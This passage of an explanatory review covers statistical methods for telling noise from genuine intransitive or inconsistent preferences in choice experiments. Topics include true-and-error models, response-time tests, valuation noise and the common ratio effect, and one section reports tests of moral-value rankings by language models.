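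If preferences change between the repeats, the bias goes the other way. Disagreement then includes real changes as well as errors, so the estimated error rate is too high and real cycles look like noise. In the earlier example with 10% of people holding a cycle, changes that raised disagreement from 32% to 36% would reduce the estimate to 6%. If more people switched from X to Y than from Y to X, the imbalance would reveal a common shift, such as the one that may have followed Butler and Pogrebna's ranking task. But if equal numbers switched each way, the data would look the same as if people had made more errors.

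Birnbaum reports simulations, carried out with Quan, in which preferences changed within a session or errors depended on one another. The tests of fit correctly rejected the model, and the test of transitivity still gave the correct result for the simulated population. This is reassuring for testing whether a population is transitive, but it's weaker support for an estimated share, which can be off by several percentage points even when the test result is correct.

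Differences in carefulness between people matter less. If the three questions are equally difficult for each transitive person, she shows a cycle half as often as she contradicts herself, so the same ratio holds for the group average. These differences affect the full model slightly more, because careless people repeat cycles by accident more often. If half of a transitive group had an error rate of 5% and the other half 35%, about 1.5% would repeat a cycle, while a model with one shared rate predicts 1.4%.

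### Small samples

Few people will answer the same question 60 times. *The individual true and error model* (Schramm, 2020) used simulations to test how well the method works with 12 or 24 blocks per person. An earlier procedure sorted the 64 possible sets of answers into 16 categories, recording the first pattern in each block and whether the second matched it exactly. This makes the usual statistical tests easier to apply but discards information about how the second pattern differed from the first.

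Schramm simulated one group of people with transitive preferences and another whose preferences formed a cycle about half the time or more, then counted how many people in each group each method classified as intransitive.

| Method | Intransitive people detected, 12 blocks | Intransitive people detected, 24 blocks | Transitive people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared test on 16 categories | 29–37% | 44–50% | about 1% |
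| Likelihood ratio test on all the data | 40–45% | 56–62% | about 1% |
| Bootstrap confidence intervals on all the data | 44–51% | 70–76% | under 1% |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | 72–87% | 85–95% | 2–4% |

The first three methods were too cautious. Their nominal false-positive rate was 5%, but their actual rate was about 1% or less, and with 12 blocks they missed around half or more of the people who held a cycle. A study that counts everyone without a significant cycle as consistent will therefore overstate the share of consistent respondents.

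The hierarchical model does better because it assumes the respondents' preference patterns come from a common distribution, so each person's answers help to estimate everyone else's. It flags a person when sometimes holding a cycle would make her data more than three times as probable as never holding one. Its estimates of how often each person held each pattern were also more accurate. With 12 blocks from each of 15 people, the mean squared error was about a third to a half lower than when the model analysed everyone separately. Schramm found that these gains persisted when the simulated people came from a different kind of distribution than the model assumed.

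People who hold a cycle only occasionally, like the student with an estimate of 8%, would be harder to detect. Birnbaum could find that student's cycle because he had 120 repeated patterns from each person, counting all four triples, rather than 12 or 24. In a short study, most people like that would pass as transitive under any of these methods, so estimating the share of people who never hold a cycle takes many more repeats than estimating how common cycles are on average.

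## What can be learned from choice frequencies and response times?

To fit a true-and-error model, researchers need to know which answers a person gave in the same round. Many experiments on transitivity instead reduce repeated answers to choice frequencies, such as choosing A over B in 13 of 20 trials. Researchers have tested transitivity on such frequencies since the 1960s but still disagree about what the results mean.

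### Two conditions on frequencies

*Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she also chooses A over C at least half the time. We would expect this of someone who has one ranking and follows it more than half the time.

The *triangle inequality* allows for more than one ranking. Write p(A,B) for the frequency with which she chooses A over B. The condition is

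1 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2.

Any ranking of three options agrees with one or two of these three choices, because agreeing with all three or with none would form a cycle. Someone who always follows a ranking, even if it changes each time, must therefore make between one and two of these choices on average. The name comes from an equivalent form, p(A,C) ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C), which resembles the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together.

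Neither condition implies the other.

| A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 30% | 180% | satisfied | satisfied |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 180% | violated | satisfied |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 250% | satisfied | violated |
| 95% | 95% | 70% | 260% | violated | violated |

### A new ranking every time

On the *random-preference* view, a person draws a new complete ranking each time she chooses. Suppose she draws A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B with equal probability. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so she makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time. These frequencies violate weak stochastic transitivity, although every ranking she uses is transitive. They satisfy the triangle inequality because they sum to exactly 200%, the maximum it allows.

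In a famous 1969 experiment, Tversky reported violations of weak stochastic transitivity. He argued that some participants ignored small differences between gambles until the differences added up, and so preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) objected that a mixture of transitive rankings could produce the same frequencies. They tested the random-preference view separately for each person by checking whether any violation of the triangle inequality was too large to be chance. With up to five options, choice frequencies fit some mixture of rankings if every triple of options satisfies this inequality.

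In Tversky's data, none was. Regenwetter and his colleagues then ran a small experiment in which 18 people made each choice 20 times, with unrelated choices in between and no way to look back at earlier answers. They concluded that the new data, like most published data, were compatible with transitive preferences.

### What frequencies leave out

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak but thought this method could not detect it. Suppose a person answers all three questions in each of 100 rounds. The first two rows below come from his examples, and the third is more extreme.

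| What she prefers | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C in 33 rounds, C-A-B in 33, B-C-A in 34 | 66% | 67% | 67% | 200% |
| One cycle in 66 rounds, the opposite cycle in 34 | 66% | 66% | 66% | 198% |
| Each cycle in 50 rounds | 50% | 50% | 50% | 150% |

The person in the first row never has a cyclic preference, and the other two always do. All three satisfy the triangle inequality, and the third also satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. She looks indifferent between the options if we see only her choice frequencies.

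Complete rounds of answers would distinguish these people. The person in the first row never chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in the same round, while the person in the second row does so in 66 rounds. Someone who drew a new ranking before each choice would give three independent answers and would produce this cycle in about 30 rounds.

Regenwetter and his colleagues assumed this kind of independence without testing it. In another example, Birnbaum invents a person whose frequencies barely satisfy the triangle inequality, with a sum of 199%. This person gives the same cycle in 71 of 200 rounds, whereas independence predicts 55, and her answers as a whole depart from independence by far more than chance would explain. A true-and-error model in which she held the cycle two-thirds of the time fits her answers almost perfectly, while the best model without cycles fits them badly.

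Real choices may not be independent either. In *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, Birnbaum (2013) imagines someone who answers one question twice in each of 20 rounds. She chooses A both times in the first 8 rounds and B both times in the other 12. Independent choices with these frequencies would disagree within a round 48% of the time, but hers never do. In experiments by Birnbaum and Bahra, some people reversed all 20 of their choices between one block of questions and another. If choices were independent, the probability of this for any two blocks would be at most one in a million. Birnbaum also found signs of dependence in the data of Regenwetter and his colleagues.

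They replied that analysing complete patterns takes more data than such small studies had collected. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) then defended using frequencies at greater length. By Birnbaum's account, they conceded that relying on frequencies gives the wrong diagnosis in some of his invented examples. But they argued that the violations of independence didn't replicate, that other tests had found none, and that his simulations didn't properly estimate the false-positive rate. They also said that conclusions from frequencies don't depend critically on independence, and that true-and-error models either assume independence too or become untestable once preferences can change between blocks.

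The claim about independence is partly right. Any mixture of rankings satisfies the triangle inequality on average, even if a person keeps the same ranking for an hour before switching. Dependence affects how large a violation must be to be significant, but not the inequality itself. The claim about testability is wrong, because a true-and-error model still fails if switches in one direction are much more common than switches in the other.

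A larger problem is that satisfying the inequality doesn't show that someone is transitive, and violating it doesn't show that she is intransitive if she makes mistakes. The people in the earlier example all prefer A to B to C, but err 5% of the time on each of the two easy questions and 30% of the time on the hard one. Their frequencies add up to 95% + 95% + 30% = 220%, so they violate the triangle inequality even though their preferences have no cycle.

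### Why slow answers are informative

Even for a single pair of options, choosing one more than half the time doesn't establish a preference for it. Suppose the strength of someone's preference for A over B is +1 on 60% of occasions and −2 on the other 40%. She chooses A 60% of the time, but the average strength is −0.2, so her underlying preference is for B. An analyst who assumes that noise is symmetric would wrongly conclude that she prefers A.

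Response times can expose the mistake because people take longer over close decisions. Psychologists have found this even when people judge which of two numbers is larger. In the example, she feels more strongly when she chooses B than when she chooses A, so she should choose B faster.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turned this into a test in *Time Will Tell*. They assume that a person's strength of preference, D, varies between occasions and that its average is her underlying preference. D is positive when she favours A. They also assume that she responds faster when D is larger in absolute value, whichever option she favours. They make no assumption about the shape of the noise or about how quickly response time falls as D grows in absolute value.

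Let F_A(t) be the share of her A choices that she makes within t seconds, and define F_B(t) in the same way. The data reveal a preference for A (or at least no preference for B) if

p(A,B) × F_A(t) ≥ p(B,A) × F_B(t) for every t.

For any deadline, the answers she gives before it must include at least as many choices of A as of B. Here are two people who each choose A 12 times and B 8 times.

| Answers within | First person: A, B | Second person: A, B |
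|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| 2 seconds | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |
| 3 seconds | 11, 7 | 10, 8 |
| Any time | 12, 8 | 12, 8 |

The first person's answers reveal a preference for A. The second person's answers don't reveal a preference, because B is ahead after one second but A is ahead at the end.

The condition works because an answer within t seconds means that D was larger than some size m, in one direction or the other. If A is never behind at any deadline, then for every m, D exceeds m at least as often as it falls below −m. The average of D is

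E[D] = ∫₀^∞ [P(D > m) − P(D < −m)] dm,

and if the expression in brackets is never negative, neither is the average.

The test is strict when choices are evenly divided and easy to pass when they are lopsided. If A is chosen 90% of the time, choices of B would have to be much faster than choices of A to violate the condition. If the noise is symmetric, the preferred option always meets the condition, given enough data, so an analyst loses nothing by dropping the symmetry assumption.

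The method depends on speed reflecting strength of preference. Random variation in response times is harmless if it is unrelated to the choice. But if someone misreads a gamble the same way every time and answers quickly, the method treats those errors as preferences.

### How many violations does the method confirm?

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) extended the method to people whose preferences may be cyclic. They applied the condition to one pair at a time. If it reveals a preference for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, they count this as a revealed violation of transitivity, which no transitive preference can explain, whatever the noise.

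The data come from two existing experiments with simple gambles, each offering one prize with some probability. In the first, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 60 people faced 20 pairs of gambles 12 times in each of four conditions. In the second, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people faced 10 pairs 20 times each while lying in a brain scanner.

One participant in the scanner chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%. But the same participant chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60%. All three choices met the response-time condition, so this is a revealed violation. Another participant had frequencies of 55%, 80% and 60% around a different cycle. These also violate weak stochastic transitivity, but one of the three choices failed the condition, so this case remains unresolved.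 In many of the revealed violations, as in the first example, the participant accepts a series of small trade-offs but rejects their combined effect.

To count violations, the researchers looked at every *loop* of options, meaning a series of comparisons that ends where it began, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. The researchers can tell whether the preferences in a loop are transitive or cyclic only if the method reveals a preference for every pair. The figures below are averages across participants.

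| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choices for which the method reveals a preference | 56.7% | 77.0% |
| Loops in which it reveals every preference | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of those loops that are revealed violations | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Loops that violate weak stochastic transitivity | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| Share of those violations that the method confirms | 19.2% | 39.6% |

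None of these figures is a share of people. 19.2% appears twice because loops with every preference revealed and loops that violate weak stochastic transitivity happened to be about equally common in the first experiment. Multiplying the averages suggests that revealed violations make up roughly 4% of all loops in the first experiment and 6–8% in the second.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call the number of revealed violations a lower bound, because some unresolved loops may also contain real cycles. They suspect that real cycles are about as common among unresolved loops as among resolved ones. Their evidence, which is only suggestive, is that violations of weak stochastic transitivity are about as common among all loops as revealed violations are among resolved ones. The results also depend on how strict the method is. A cruder test, which checks only whether a person was quick on average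 in every choice around the loop, would have classed 54% of the violations in the first experiment, and 90% in the second, as hard to attribute to noise.

In the first experiment, revealed violations made up between 2% and 40% of each person's resolved loops. If one such violation makes a person inconsistent, then none of the participants was a consistent respondent. But each person had so many loops that a few false violations would be enough to produce this result.

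False violations are possible because the theorem applies to a person's true frequencies and response times, but an experiment provides only a sample of them. Suppose someone has no preference between two gambles, and her speed is unrelated to her choices. If we sort 20 of her answers from fastest to slowest and keep a running count for each gamble, there is about a 35% chance that one gamble never falls behind, in which case the raw data will appear to reveal a preference for it. If this happens for all three pairs in a triple, the apparent preferences form a cycle a quarter of the time. The researchers estimated distributions of response times instead of comparing raw counts, so their rate of false positives may differ.

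Most participants clearly had preferences, since the method revealed far more than 35% of them. The risk is greatest for close choices, and misjudging one is enough to turn a ranking into a cycle. The participant above chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60% of trials, about 12 out of 20. Someone whose true rate of choosing the $400 gamble was 60% would still choose the $450 one at least 12 times in about 6% of such samples. The researchers call their evidence conclusive, which is too strong. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice*, a 2026 article in *Psychological Review*, still calls violations of transitivity rare and subject to debate.

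### Careless errors and close calls

Most studies have neither response times nor many repetitions, so the analyst has to decide which errors to allow. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, compared two ways of allowing for errors. They asked people in Israel how they would ideally divide a public budget among three areas, then gave them ten choices between pairs of less ideal budgets.

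One poll tested for *star-shaped* preferences, meaning that people prefer one budget to another if it lies on the straight line between that other budget and their ideal. Another poll tested for *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that people prefer the budget that is closer to their ideal in at least one area and no further away in any. An allowance for inattention permits any one wrong answer out of ten. An allowance for closeness permits any wrong answer if the gap between the two budgets is at most 20% of the distance from the worse budget to the ideal.

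| Condition | No errors allowed | One slip in ten | Close pairs forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-shaped (84 people) | 40 (48%) | 63 (75%) | 50 (60%) |
| Single-peaked (87 people) | 66 (76%) | 79 (91%) | 69 (79%) |

For star-shaped preferences, the apparent share of consistent respondents is 48%, 60% or 75%, depending on the error model. Allowing each person one mistake adds 23 people to the consistent group, compared with only 10 when mistakes are allowed on pairs of similar budgets. Amster and colleagues conclude that inattention describes the errors better. People did make more mistakes on the most similar pairs, where 77% of answers were consistent compared with 88% overall, but many errors occurred when the budgets were far apart.

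The two allowances still don't give the true share. Suppose consistent people err on 5% of questions, and everyone else gives the expected answer 60% of the time. A consistent person then passes the strict test 60% of the time and the test that allows one slip 91% of the time, while the others pass less than 1% and about 5% of the time. At these rates, the observed 48% and 75% both imply a true share of around 80%, which is higher than either count. Other assumptions would also fit, however, and nobody can check the 5% error rate without repeated questions. The polls also excluded people who failed to choose their own ideal budget when it was on offer, which removed more than a third of the responses and presumably much of the noise.

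Another poll tested transitivity with four sets of three budgets. Of 76 people, 69 (91%) gave no cycle in any set. If everyone were transitive, an error rate of about 2.5% per choice would account for the other seven. But someone who flipped a coin for every answer would have a 32% chance of avoiding a cycle in all four sets, so the 91% may include a few people who were not paying attention.

### Differences between people

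When researchers pool answers from many people, the frequencies can look inconsistent even if nobody makes an error. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) takes an example from a snack experiment. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58%, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61%.

These frequencies satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate a stronger condition. In standard models of noisy choice, the frequency depends only on how far apart two options are in utility. KitKat should be further from Fruit Snacks than from M&M's, so people should choose it over Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time. One explanation for the 61% is that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit snacks, so people err more. But the following population produces exactly the same frequencies without any errors.

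| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Si developed a statistical test of whether differences between people are enough to explain the pooled choices, and applied it to this experiment and to another in which people judged how similar images were. In both, differences between people explained them better than the difficulty of the comparisons did. Pooling can even produce a full cycle. If three equal groups have the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, their pooled frequencies are the same as those of the single person who drew a new ranking every time. Here too, the true share of consistent respondents is 100%.

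Differences between people can't explain every pattern of choice frequencies. Suppose a population chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C only 60%. The shares choosing A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 220%, but in any mixture of error-free transitive people they sum to at most 200%. A single person who ranks the options A-B-C but finds A and C hard to compare could produce these frequencies.

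### How often must a choice follow the ranking?

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied different error models to the choices of five language models. They gave each language model pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each act described violated one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty, which makes 21 pairs of principles. They used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per language model and 60 in total.

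People have to repeat a choice many times before a researcher can estimate its frequency. For these models, the researchers could read the probability of each answer directly, so the results contain no sampling error. They tested whether each set followed a single ranking at least half the time on every pair (weak stochastic transitivity), whether it did so at least 90% of the time, and whether it fitted a mixture of rankings.

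| Requirement | Sets that pass, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time | 36 (60%) |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time | 8 (13%) |
| Any mixture of rankings | 13 (22%) |

The 60% is far above chance, since a set would form a ranking only 0.24% of the time if a coin flip decided which option was more likely in each of the 21 pairs. The 90% threshold tests how decisive a model is as well as whether its choices are transitive, so the drop to 13% doesn't mean that most of the 36 rankings were false. A person who finds two options almost equally bad might choose one of them 60% of the time and still have a transitive ranking. DeepSeek's model satisfied the weaker requirement in 9 of its 12 sets and the stricter one in none, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 satisfied the weaker one in 10 and the stricter one in 6.

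No single threshold would correct for the effect of presentation order. When the researchers swapped the two descriptions in every pair, the ranking or the list of violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. A tendency to favour whichever option comes first is a systematic error, so repeating the same prompt doesn't remove it. The models also ran with reasoning switched off, and the results might differ with it on.

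Averaging hid most of these inconsistencies. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture test. The average for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 separate sets did. For three models, the ranking from the average matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Pooling can therefore hide intransitive choices, just as it can create a cycle among transitive people.

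## How is noise separated from violations when answers are amounts?

A choice between two options either matches a person's preference or contradicts it, so an error rate can describe the noise. Stated amounts, however, are nearly always slightly off. A respondent whose real weight for back pain is 0.62 at every duration might state 0.604 for 10 years and 0.651 for 30. If respondents can use any number of decimals, the probability that two such answers agree exactly is zero, so a researcher who requires equal weights would find no consistent respondents even if everyone satisfied constant proportional tradeoff.

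In practice, some people do give equal weights because they round. Suppose respondents round to the nearest year in the ten-year question and to the nearest five years in the thirty-year one. Someone with a real weight of 0.65 at both durations answers 6 or 7 and then 20, and fails. Someone with real weights of 0.52 and 0.48 answers 5 and then 15, which gives a weight of 0.50 both times, and passes.

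Requiring exact equality would be too strict even without noise. If real weights can take any value, hardly anybody has exactly the same weight at two durations, so the true share of consistent respondents is close to zero. One solution is to choose a tolerance and estimate the share of people whose real weights differ by no more than, say, 0.05. Another is to assume that some people have a difference of exactly zero and estimate how many.

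### Subtracting the noise

The measurement-error model treats each stated weight as the real weight plus an error that averages zero. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe stated values of gambles in the same way. Let δ be the difference between a person's real weights for 10 and 30 years, and D the difference between her stated ones. Then

D = δ + ε₁₀ − ε₃₀,

where ε₁₀ and ε₃₀ are the errors in the two answers. If the errors are independent of each other and of the real weights, the variances add up:

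Var(D) = Var(δ) + Var(ε₁₀) + Var(ε₃₀).

Asking each question twice makes it possible to estimate the last two terms. When a person answers the ten-year question twice, her real weight cancels out of the difference between the answers, so the difference has twice the variance of a single error. The same is true of the thirty-year question.

As an illustration, suppose that D has a standard deviation of 0.12 and that repeats show noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 in each answer. Then

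Var(δ) = 0.12² − 2 × 0.07² = 0.0144 − 0.0098 = 0.0046,

so the real differences have a standard deviation of about 0.068. If the differences are normally distributed around zero, 32% of people give weights within 0.05 of each other, but 54% have real weights that close. We can't apply this correction to the 1997 experiment, because the students answered each question only once.

The result is very sensitive to the estimate of noise.

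| Noise in each answer | Standard deviation of real differences | Real weights within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 32% |
| 0.05 | 0.097 | 39% |
| 0.06 | 0.085 | 44% |
| 0.07 | 0.068 | 54% |
| 0.08 | 0.040 | 79% |

Noise above 0.085 would imply more variance than was observed. If 100 people repeat each question once and the noise is really 0.07, the 95% confidence interval from either question runs from about 0.06 to 0.08, and the table shows how the share changes across that range. Asking each question more often narrows the interval and also shrinks the correction. If everyone answered each question four times and the researcher averaged the answers, 45% would be within 0.05 before any correction.

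The timing of the repeats also matters. On a gloomy day, a respondent may give low weights at both durations, and the shift cancels out when we compare them. If she repeats the questions a fortnight later in a better mood, the shift counts as noise, so the analyst subtracts too much noise and overstates the share of consistent respondents. Repeats within one session avoid this but, as with repeated choices, they don't detect errors that people copy from memory or make the same way every time.

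### The same variance with different shares

The 54% also depends on the assumption that the real differences are normally distributed. We can learn the variance of these differences from repeats, but not the shape of their distribution, and very different populations can have a variance of 0.0046. In the next table, the noise is normal and the same size as before.

| Real differences | Stated weights within 0.05 | Real weights within 0.05 |
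|---|---|---|
| Everyone at +0.068 or −0.068 | 31% | 0% |
| Half at zero, half at ±0.096 | 32% | 50% |
| Normal distribution | 32% | 54% |
| 80% at zero, 20% at ±0.152 | 34% | 80% |

The true share rises from 0% to 80% while the apparent share barely changes. With 172 respondents, the apparent share would have a standard error of nearly four percentage points, which is more than the difference between the first and last rows. An analyst would use the whole distribution of stated differences instead of one count, but she would still need a large sample and have to know the shape of the noise.

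The second and fourth rows also show the problem with assuming that one group's differences are exactly zero. If π is the share of people in that group and τ is the standard deviation of everyone else's differences, the repeated answers determine only the product (1 − π)τ². A large consistent group with a few people far from zero therefore fits the data as well as a small consistent group with many people close to zero.

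Real data often aren't normal. In the valuations that O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed, the median was $2.77 above the mean. In time trade-off studies, answers cluster at certain values because some people choose round numbers or refuse to give up any time. A nonzero average difference also changes the result. If weights fell by 0.03 on average in the normal example, 50% of people rather than 54% would have real weights within 0.05 of each other.

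### Choices against valuations

A researcher can ask a person which of two options they prefer, or what amount would make the two equally good to them. O'Donoghue and colleagues call the first kind of answer a choice and the second a *valuation*, and ask whether both measure the same preferences.

Psychologists began to doubt this in 1971, when Lichtenstein and Slovic reported *preference reversals*. People often chose a gamble with a high chance of a moderate prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the one with the large prize. The opposite contradiction was much less common. Some researchers concluded that people form their preferences in response to the question instead of having stable ones. Others thought one of the two methods, choosing or pricing, must be biased.

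The usual test compares the share of people who choose the safer option with the share whose valuations favour it. But these shares can differ even if everybody's preferences are stable. Suppose a gamble is worth $14 to someone, and noise has a standard deviation of $4 in her choices and $2 in her valuations. She chooses a certain $12 over the gamble 31% of the time but values the gamble below $12 only 16% of the time, so she looks more cautious when choosing than when valuing. If the certain amount is $16, she chooses it 69% of the time and values the gamble below it 84% of the time, so she looks less cautious when choosing.

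#### What stable preferences allow

If noise only has to average zero, any pair of probabilities is possible. If it must also be symmetric, both probabilities must be on the same side of one half, because symmetric noise cannot make a person favour her less preferred option more than half the time.

Noise can make a group's choices mostly favour one option and its valuations mostly favour the other, even if each person's choices and valuations usually favour the same option. Suppose half the people prefer the safer option and always choose it, but their valuations are so noisy that they favour it only just over half the time. The other half prefer the riskier option and always value it more highly, but choose it only just over half the time. Then about 75% of the group choose the safer option, while valuations favour it for only about 25%, though no one's preferences have changed.

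O'Donoghue and colleagues plotted the two shares as a point in a square and worked out which points are possible under different assumptions. They then tested two sets of experiments. The first has 323 earlier experiments, 314 from studies of preference reversals and nine from studies that compared single choices with lists of choices. The second has 424 experiments in which the same people gave both choices and valuations. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues ran these for *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024) and *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026).

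| Assumptions besides stable preferences | Part of the square allowed | Rejected, 323 experiments | Rejected, 424 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same noise in both tasks | a line | 67% | 55% |
| Symmetric noise | 75% | 3% | 0% |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences | 67% | 9% | 0.5% |
| As above, with symmetric preferences | 50% | 20% | 12% |

More of the experiments fall outside the allowed region than are rejected. Under the last set of assumptions, 45% of the earlier experiments and 23% of the newer ones fall outside it, but sampling error could explain about half of these cases.

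The usual test therefore rejects stable preferences mainly because it assumes identical noise. But the new tests reject so rarely partly because they are weak. Even the strictest allows half of all possible results.

#### Linking each person's answers

The 424 experiments allow stronger tests because they record each person's choice alongside her valuation. A stated value isn't the best estimate of a real one, so it would be a mistake to check whether people who valued a gamble at exactly the amount on offer take the money half the time. If the average valuation is $30 and someone states $40, her answer probably includes a positive error, and her real value is likely to be between the two. She should therefore take a certain $40 more than half the time. By the same reasoning, someone who states $20 should take a certain $20 less than half the time.

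O'Donoghue and colleagues had 3,280 observations where the stated value was close to the amount on offer. Respondents chose the safer option 63% of the time when that amount was above the average valuation, as predicted, but also 55% of the time when it was below, where the prediction was less than half.

For a more precise test, the researchers assumed that preferences and noise were normally distributed. They sorted the experiments into 84 groupings, each with one valuation task and several amounts on offer. Using one estimation method, they rejected the hypothesis that average preferences were the same in choices and valuations in 65 groupings (77%). Using another, they rejected it in 69 (82%).

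These are shares of groupings, not people. Each grouping had about 815 people, so the tests could detect small differences, but many of the differences were not small. If preferences were stable, people who stated exactly the average valuation and were then offered that amount would take the safer option half the time. The first method's estimates ranged from 40% to 68% for the middle half of the groupings.

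Choices implied more caution than valuations in about half the groupings and less in the other half, which doesn't fit the traditional pattern. People tended to be more cautious in choices when they compared a sure amount with a gamble that had two outcomes, and more cautious in valuations when the gamble had three. The difference had no clear direction when they compared two gambles. Some rejections may result from assuming normality, since the valuations were skewed.

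Choices also varied about twice as much as valuations, so if preferences are stable, choices are much noisier. A researcher who wants to correct stated amounts for noise should therefore measure that noise by repeating questions that ask for amounts. An error rate from choices about back pain would be a poor measure of the noise in stated healthy years.

### The dispute about the common ratio effect

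The difference between choices and valuations is central to a current argument about expected utility theory. In this theory, a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding the results. Suppose she can have 16 francs for certain or an 80% chance of 21 francs. Now divide both probabilities by four, which gives a 25% chance of 16 francs or a 20% chance of 21. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, she prefers the safer option in the first pair when

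u(16) > 0.8 × u(21),

and in the second pair when 0.25 × u(16) > 0.2 × u(21). These are the same condition, so she must choose the safer option both times or the riskier one both times. Many people instead take the certain 16 francs in the first pair and the 20% chance of 21 in the second. This is the *common ratio effect*. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann re-examined 143 experimental designs in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2023), and found the effect in 85, no effect in 43 and the opposite effect in 15.

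Noise can produce the common ratio pattern even when everyone's preferences obey expected utility theory. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so if the noise stays the same size, people make more errors in the second pair. Suppose everyone prefers the safer option, and the difference in expected utility in the first pair equals one standard deviation of the noise. Then 84% choose the safer option in the first pair but only 60% do in the second. As a result, 34% of people show the common ratio pattern and 10% show the opposite pattern.

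#### Evidence from valuations

McGranaghan and colleagues therefore used valuations. For pairs like these, a researcher asks people what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of 21 francs, and then what amount, won with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 21 francs. Under expected utility, the two answers must be the same, much as the weight must be the same at every duration under constant proportional tradeoff. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. They also gave the same people paired choices and showed how noise could create the common ratio effect in people who had no such preference.

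Finding no systematic direction doesn't establish that most people satisfy expected utility, just as the even split between rising and falling weights didn't establish that most people satisfy constant proportional tradeoff. The participants differed a great deal from one another.

#### Evidence from repeated choices

In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues agree that noise could explain the older evidence but dispute that it does. They had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices 11 times and used the response-time method to recover each student's preferences. Three sets of choices tested the common ratio effect. For each set, this table covers the students whose preferences the method revealed in both pairs.

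| Set | Students | Prefer riskier option, first pair | Prefer riskier option, second pair | Minimum share who reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 94 | 9% | 61% | 52% |
| II | 95 | 12% | 65% | 54% |
| III | 97 | 14% | 52% | 37% |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. The share of students who preferred the riskier option only in the second pair must exceed the share who preferred it only in the first by this difference, so at least that share violated expected utility. Even if every student without a revealed preference obeyed the theory, between 31% and 44% of all 115 students would violate it, depending on the set.

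With only 11 answers per choice, the method can again misjudge close preferences. Someone who really favours the safer option 60% of the time would choose the riskier one more often in about a quarter of such samples. That is well below the 52–65% in the table, so this kind of error can't explain the whole effect. The *common consequence effect*, a related violation that researchers test for by removing the same chance of a prize from both options, was weaker and didn't appear in one of its three sets.

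Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also question the valuations. One of McGranaghan and colleagues' tests requires symmetric noise. If choice noise were symmetric, the response-time condition should always hold, but it failed for about 10% of choices in the new experiment and for up to 43% in earlier ones. Small samples can also make the condition fail, and noise in choices may differ from noise in valuations, so these failures are weaker evidence than they appear.

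#### What kind of noise?

In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out that the argument from noise depends on where the noise enters. In the example above, it is added to the utility of each whole gamble. But a person's utility for money might instead vary from one occasion to the next, with her preferences obeying expected utility each time. She would then choose the safer option equally often in both pairs, so this kind of noise couldn't create the common ratio effect.

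They also show that average valuations can mislead. Suppose utility is the square root of money, and a gamble is worth $16 to someone, so its utility is 4. Suppose also that noise in the first valuation has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the utility scale. In the second valuation, every utility difference is a quarter of the size, so the same noise has a standard deviation of 1. Converting utility back to dollars means squaring it, so positive errors raise the answer by more than negative errors of the same size lower it. The average answers are therefore about $16.06 and $17. But this bias would make people appear to have a common ratio preference, so it doesn't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. Other forms of noise could push valuations in either direction.

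Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a stricter test of choices, which counts a common ratio effect only if the safer option is chosen more than half the time in the first pair and less than half the time in the second. In the earlier example, where noise reduced the safer option's share from 84% to 60%, this test correctly finds no violation. In their reanalysis of the 143 designs, 41% showed the common ratio effect by this test and 7% showed the opposite effect.

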